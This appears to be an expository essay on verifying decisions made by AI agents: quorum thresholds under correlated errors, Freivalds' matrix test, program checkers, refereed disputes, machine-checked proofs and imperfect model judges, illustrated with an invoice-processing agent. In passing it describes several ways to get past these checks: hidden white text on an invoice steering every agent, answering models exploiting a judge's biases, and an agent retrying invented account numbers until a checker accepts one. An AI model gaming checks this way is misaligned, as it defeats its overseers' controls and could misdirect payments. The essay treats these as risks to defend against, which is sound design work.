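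He and Yu prove that no rule based only on votes can guarantee a correct decision. Any useful rule must approve a record on some pattern of votes, say eight signed endorsements out of ten. Those endorsements could come from agents that read a right record correctly or from agents that misread a wrong one. The votes are the same in both cases, so the rule approves both records. If nothing limits how often the agents err together, eight of them might misread the wrong record every time, and the rule would then always approve it.

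Requiring unanimity or giving some agents more weight doesn't help, because the argument covers every rule that uses only the votes and the voters' identities. The conclusion follows almost directly from allowing the agents to make any error together, but the theorem is still useful because it shows that a designer has to add something. He and Yu list four options: a deterministic test of correctness, a trusted verifier, independent evidence that the action is right, or a limit on how many honest agents endorse the same wrong action. The first three are forms of checking. The fourth keeps the vote, but the company has to find the limit another way.

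### Thresholds for a quorum

Suppose there are N agents, of which at most f may do anything. At most e of the honest ones endorse any given wrong record. For any given right record, at most u of the honest ones fail to provide a usable endorsement, because they reject it, abstain or run out of time. The quorum then has to meet three conditions:

- A wrong record can collect at most f + e endorsements, so q > f + e.
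- A right record can count on only N − f − u endorsements, because the f arbitrary agents may not vote. So q ≤ N − f − u.
- Two conflicting records must not both pass. Any two quorums share at least 2q − N agents, and at least one of these must be honest, so 2q − N > f.

These are the thresholds in the paper. Some quorum satisfies all three if

$$N>2f+e+u\quad\text{and}\quad N>3f+2u$$

If e and u are both zero, the second condition gives the familiar 3f + 1 agents.

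The number e doesn't appear in the third condition because an honest agent endorses only one of two conflicting records, even if it picks the wrong one. The deceitful replicas of Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, by contrast, send conflicting messages. He and Yu wrongly say those replicas can't do this, but the mistake doesn't affect their own thresholds.

With ten agents, f = 1 and u = 1, a correct record is sure to get at least eight endorsements, and the third condition requires a quorum of at least six.

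| Honest agents that may endorse the same wrong record (e) | Smallest safe quorum | Largest quorum a right record can reach | Possible quorums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 6 | 8 | 6, 7 or 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | 8 | None |

A quorum of seven therefore works even if five honest reviewers endorse the same wrong record. At e = 7, no quorum works. Adding an eleventh agent would make a quorum possible if e stayed at seven. But if the new agent is a copy that shares the error, e rises to eight and still no quorum works. Similarly, extra copies cannot lower the floor set by a common cause.

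Stricter reviewers might endorse fewer wrong records, but they might also reject more right ones. If u rises to three, a right record is guaranteed only six endorsements, and a quorum of six is safe only if e is at most four.

### Estimating the number of shared errors

To estimate e, the company needs records that it knows to be wrong. It can show each one to all the reviewers and count the endorsements. He and Yu illustrate the calculation with invented figures for seven agents and f = 1. In a group of seven copies of one model, e is five and u is two, so a safe quorum would need seven endorsements, but a right action can count on only four. In a group drawn from three model families, e is two and u is one, and a quorum of exactly five works. Because the figures are invented, they are not evidence that mixing models reduces e by that much.

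As with the vote among five agents, error rates and the correlation between each pair aren't enough to calculate e. Suppose three agents each err half the time. In one group, either none or exactly two err, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. In another, either exactly one or all three err, again with four equally likely combinations. In both groups, any two agents err independently, but all three never err together in the first group and do so a quarter of the time in the second.

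He and Yu's example looks for the smallest e that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of wrong actions would exceed. With 500 wrong test cases, it can accept a value that about 3% of them exceeded. Their definition of e for a whole workload is stricter because it requires every wrong action to stay within e. If each wrong record independently has a 5% chance of exceeding e, a workload with 100 wrong records has a 99.4% chance of including at least one that does, so the company would have to aim for a rate much lower than 5%. As with shared errors, confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 test cases with none over the limit.

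The estimate also goes out of date. He and Yu suggest repeating it every 30 days, and immediately if a model, its software or its sources of information change. They also recommend running test cases continually, because a supplier may update a model without telling anyone.

Attackers who choose the tasks cause a more serious problem, because the estimate describes an average mix of records. Suppose one in every 1,000 wrong records gets endorsements from all nine honest reviewers. A random sample of 500 wrong records would contain no such record 61% of the time. An attacker who finds one can submit only that record, so that e is nine every time.

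He and Yu propose either setting a limit on e that holds for every input the attacker could submit, or counting the agents the attacker can influence as part of f. The first option requires knowing the worst possible input, and no attacker or tester can try every input. The second soon makes a quorum impossible. With ten agents and u = 1, no quorum is possible at f = 3, even if the other agents never endorse a wrong record, and white text on an invoice could influence all ten agents.

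### Freivalds' test

A checker tests whether an output is correct without trusting whoever produced it, so checking doesn't require knowing how many agents are faulty. *Verification Protocols with Sub-Linear Communication for Polynomial Matrix Operations* (2018) describes protocols that verify a result regardless of how it was obtained.

Freivalds' test from 1977 is a simple example. It checks a claim that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, each a grid of numbers with n rows and n columns. The standard way to compute the product takes n³ multiplications. The checker instead picks a list r of n random bits and compares A(Br) with Cr. This means multiplying a matrix by a list three times, which takes only n² multiplications each time.

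Suppose an agent makes this claim:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of C should be 50. If the random vector r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the test catches the error. If r is (1, 0), then A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the wrong product passes because the second column of C, which contains the error, is multiplied by zero. Two of the four possible choices of r reveal the error.

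A wrong product of any size passes with probability at most one half, a result that *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) attributes to Freivalds. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Fix every bit of the random vector r except the j-th. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr, so at most one of the two values can make that entry zero.

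Repeating the test with fresh bits halves the bound each time, so after 20 rounds it is below one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about six billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the standard method. If the calculations use whole numbers modulo a prime p, and r contains random numbers from 0 to p − 1 instead of bits, *Maverick* (2026) gives an error bound of 1/p. With a prime just above two billion, one round brings the bound below one in two billion.

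The bound is the same whether C is wrong because of a random slip, an error that every agent shares, or an attack. But it holds only if the agent commits to C before learning r. If the agent knows that r will be (1, 1), it can add five to one entry of the correct product and subtract five from the other entry in the same row, and the wrong product will pass. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) adds that the system must use the same product it checked. Otherwise an agent could submit a correct product for checking and then use a wrong one.

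Fixed checks lack this protection. An older method adds checksums to the matrices, but *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* points out that these checksums fail to detect infinitely many error patterns.

*Maverick* is about checking language-model computations, which are mostly matrix multiplications. Such a check can show that an untrusted server ran the model correctly, but the model itself can still make mistakes, such as misreading an invoice. Freivalds' test also saves no work when the server multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers, because checking the result takes as much computation as producing it.

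### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan extended checking to programs in general. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes their checker as a program that runs after another program, P, and either certifies that P was right on a given input or declares P faulty. The checker may run P again on other inputs.

*A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (2014) contrasts a checker with a self-tester, which determines whether P is right on most inputs. The company's tests on invoices with known account numbers are closer to self-testing. They help with ordinary invoices, but a checker is more useful against an attacker because it tests the answer for the invoice that arrived.

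For some tasks, a checker can turn good average performance into a guarantee for every input. Suppose P should multiply numbers by 7, and all numbers wrap round to zero at one million. To check P's answer for x, the checker picks a random number r and tests whether

$$P(x+r)-P(r)=P(x)$$

The numbers x + r and r are each equally likely to be any number in the range. If P errs on 1% of inputs, each of the two extra answers is wrong with probability 1%. A wrong answer for x therefore passes at most 2% of the time, even if an attacker chose x. This bound requires P to answer each call without taking the others into account, which an agent with a memory might not do. The method also depends on the structure of multiplication, and a task such as checking a suspicious invoice has no equivalent way to disguise the input with a random one.

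Another approach is to have the program supply evidence that makes its answer easy to check. The software library LEDA does this for problems such as matching, where a program pairs up connected points in a network without using any point twice. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) reports that one of its authors used to argue that such checkers were simple enough to assume correct. When the researchers tried to prove LEDA's matching checker correct, they found that it never tested whether the paired points were connected. Checkers can be wrong too, but a small checker is easier to verify than the program whose answers it checks.

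### Relying on one honest party

A referee with little computing power can settle a dispute between two parties if one of them is honest. Suppose both claim to have solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks but disagree about the position after 1,048,575 moves. The referee asks each for the position halfway through. If the answers match, the referee searches the second half in the same way, and otherwise the first half. After about 20 questions, the referee has found a single move on which the parties differ and can check it against the procedure. The honest party's move will be correct, so the referee rejects the other's answer.

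With more parties, the referee can settle disagreements one at a time until all the remaining answers match. This requires only one honest party, whereas a majority vote needs more honest parties than dishonest ones.

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) use a similar idea to choose the better of two predictive models. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer takes an expensive experiment. In the simplest version, a researcher sends sample proteins to two parties, and each reports the models' predictions and the true answers. If the reports differ, the researcher checks one disputed value and then relies on the party that reported it correctly. Without the two parties, the researcher could need on the order of 10,000 experiments to pick a model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the better one's.

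Here an honest party has to be right about everything it reports, and an invoice agent with a 1% error rate isn't. If two such agents process 1,000 invoices and err independently, they will disagree on about 20. Checking only one of those invoices would not show which agent to trust on the other 19, so the company would have to check all 20, which is still much less work than checking the whole batch. But if both agents misread a bank's format in the same way, their answers will match and the company will not know to check them.

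### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small independent program can verify any computer-generated proof. The researchers had used a long computer search to prove a result about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort any list of a given length. Their program recorded about 70 million intermediate results, and an independent program checked them in just over six hours without repeating the search. To rule out errors in that checker, the researchers then derived a new one from a formal proof of the underlying theory.

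The same approach works when an AI model writes the proof. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude proved the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, working largely on its own for 11 days. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust Claude. People only need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

A software example followed in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers had already fuzzed these libraries, running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any caused a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically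 converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, they rule out crashes on every input, including any that an attacker might choose, which a million successful tests could not do.

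### When the specification is wrong or missing

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. If the specification only rules out crashes, a library that returns a wrong number can still satisfy it. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026).

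Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification takes up more of the work. They discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a formal version of some of Anthropic's code and produced 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but say such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

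A specification for the invoice task might require the record to match the account number on the invoice. A forged invoice would pass, because a checker can't detect errors that were already in its input, as *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) points out. Requiring a valid account number wouldn't help, because the attacker's account is also valid. The company needs to know whether the account belongs to the supplier, and neither the invoice nor the number can prove that.

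Some requirements are also hard to state formally. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that even TLA+, a widely used language for specifying systems, can't express every property a designer might want to verify. Whether to pay a disputed invoice, for example, may depend on what two people agreed by telephone. For such tasks, the company may have to limit what the agent can do or leave the decision to a person.

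Even a clear specification doesn't guarantee a quick check. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a conference schedule that has to meet a list of requirements, such as not double-booking a room. If the organiser checks one requirement at random, a bad schedule fails with a probability of at least one divided by the number of requirements. With 100 requirements and one violation, the organiser would need about 300 independent random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, so checking all 100 is easier. Freivalds' test is quick because, for any wrong product, at least half of its possible questions expose the error.

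Extra checks can also lead a person to reject correct work. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and any mistake leads to a rejection, a correct schedule passes all 20 checks only 67% of the time.

### Selecting answers with an imperfect checker

When no exact checker exists, a company can ask another language model to judge the answers. Zhang and colleagues would count its judgement as evidence only if its chance of accepting a false claim has a known upper limit, whatever the answering model does. Average accuracy isn't enough, because the answering model can exploit the judge's biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

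A checker with a low error rate can still accept mostly wrong answers. Suppose 0.1% of candidate answers are right, and the checker accepts every right one and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a million candidates, it accepts 1,000 right answers and 9,990 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the general formula. If a candidate is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right candidates with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, the share of accepted candidates that are right is

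$$\frac{p\beta}{p\beta+(1-p)\alpha}$$

For 99% of accepted answers to be right in this example, the checker could accept no more than about one wrong candidate in 100,000. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test would easily meet that standard.

Another option is to use several checkers. If they all erred independently, a second checker with the same error rates as the first would raise the share of right answers from 9% to 91%, and a third would raise it to 99.9%. But Aksu also proves that any number of checkers reading the same evidence can do no better than the best possible decision based on that evidence. For example, a second reading of a blurred scan may correct a slip in the first, but it can't recover digits that the scan doesn't show.

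The formula also assumes that the checker is as likely to accept the errors the agent makes as the errors used to measure α. Suppose the company tests its checker on records with randomly swapped digits, and the checker accepts 1% of them. In the next batch, the agent makes ten errors of that kind and misreads the bank format on 30 invoices. If the checker runs on the same model and misreads the format too, it will accept all 30, and its false-acceptance rate in that batch will be about 75%.

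When no right answer is available, retrying after each rejection makes it more likely that a wrong one will be accepted. Suppose an agent keeps inventing endings for an unreadable account number until the checker accepts one. If each wrong number independently has a 1% chance of being accepted, the agent, like an attacker who keeps trying, will probably get one through within 100 attempts and almost certainly within 500. The company therefore has to limit the agent's attempts or have the checker reject every record whose scan is unreadable.
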